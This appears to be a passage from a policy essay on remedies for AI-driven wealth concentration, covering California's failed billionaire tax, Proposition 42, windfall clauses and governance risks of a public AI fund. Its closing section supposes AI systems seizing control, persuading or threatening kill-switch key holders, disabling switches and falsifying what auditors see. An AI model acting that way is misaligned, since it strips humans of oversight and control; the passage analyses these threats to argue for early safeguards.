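This supports the timing objection to the remedies for AI wealth, which is that they require the political power people are afraid of losing. Californians can still vote, and most still have jobs that someone needs them to do. If they couldn't tax billionaires in 2026, taxing them may be harder after AI has made the billionaires richer and the voters' work less valuable. Wesley Hussey, a political scientist quoted in WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, doubts that the electorate will be so favourable again soon.

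But the tax won 47% of the vote even though its opponents outspent its supporters by more than ten to one. Many people who opposed it were not rich. WFTV reports that voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, while Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners. Californians also extended a tax on incomes above $371,000. The rich were much more successful at blocking a new and complicated tax than at stopping redistribution in general.

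Proposition 42 isn't necessarily permanent either, because voters can repeal it even though the legislature can't. The union could propose another constitutional amendment to cancel the ban, and its leaders say they may try again in 2028 (Paviour, *Proposition 42 passes, creating new obstacle to future California wealth taxes*).

A national tax would be harder to avoid by moving to another state. Dolan and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* that Newsom proposed one as an alternative. But the US Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether this rule applies to a wealth tax. Sanders's stock tax could face the same challenge.

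The windfall clause partly avoids the problem by setting terms before anyone has the money. Irwin and colleagues similarly want governments to pass a token tax early but phase it in only after AI profits become very large. People may accept such rules more easily when they don't know who will have to pay. The California donors knew exactly what the tax would cost them, and they had the money to fight it.

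Opponents of a tax passed early could still repeal it if they later won control of the legislature. Shares held in citizens' own names might last longer, because taking them away would anger millions of owners. Rules about armed machines are more urgent and should come before the machines replace soldiers who could refuse orders, because afterwards there might be nobody able to enforce them.

### Could early rules make things worse?

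Regulators who act early also know less, and their rules might protect the companies they were meant to restrain. Suppose an audit cost $10 million a year. That would be about 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but half the revenue of a startup that earned $20 million. A safety rule could leave the industry with fewer companies. Exempting small firms would help, although a small firm could still build a dangerous system.

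Anthropic denies that the policies it supports are for its own benefit and says they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That may be true, but a company can gain from scrutiny that hurts its competitors more. Public ownership could also protect the leading companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government that depended on their dividends would have a reason to avoid rules that reduced their profits.

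A public fund could also give the state too much power. Under Sanders's bill, the public would own half the stock of every large AI company, and seven commissioners would vote those shares. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If one party controlled the presidency and Congress, it might fill the commission with loyalists and use their votes to influence which information chatbots gave people or which customers could buy computing power.

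The fund could hold shares without votes, but the public would then receive income and have no control. Giving votes to individual citizens would make it harder for a president to control all the votes, though most small shareholders never vote. A government could also divide the shares among several funds with different ways of choosing their managers. This would cost more to run, and the managers might disagree about what the companies should do, but nobody could gain control of all the public's shares by taking over a single commission.

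### If AI systems held the control

Most of these proposals would fail if AI systems, rather than people, controlled the machines. A basic income, a public fund, a citizen's shares, token taxes and windfall clauses would work only to the extent that those systems chose to honour them, which they might do for the reasons given in work on AI property rights. Campaign finance rules could make it harder for an AI system to buy influence while it still needed politicians, but not once it no longer needed them.

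Competition law might still help if it had left several independent systems that people could play off against one another.

Kill switches and human approvals would work only if they were physically enforced. A rule requiring an AI system to ask permission is useless if the system can ignore it, but a weapon that cannot fire until two people turn keys might still be safe. But the system could try to persuade or threaten the key holders, or build weapons without locks. A kill switch would give people leverage only until the system could disable it or replace the machines that the switch shuts down.

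Training AI systems to obey the law helps against both dangers, because a law-abiding system would neither seize power for itself nor help its owner do so. But if a system had already seized power, the training would have failed. Audits also have to come early. Auditors who found a hidden goal before a company released its system could stop the release, but a system that already ran the auditors' computers could falsify what they saw.
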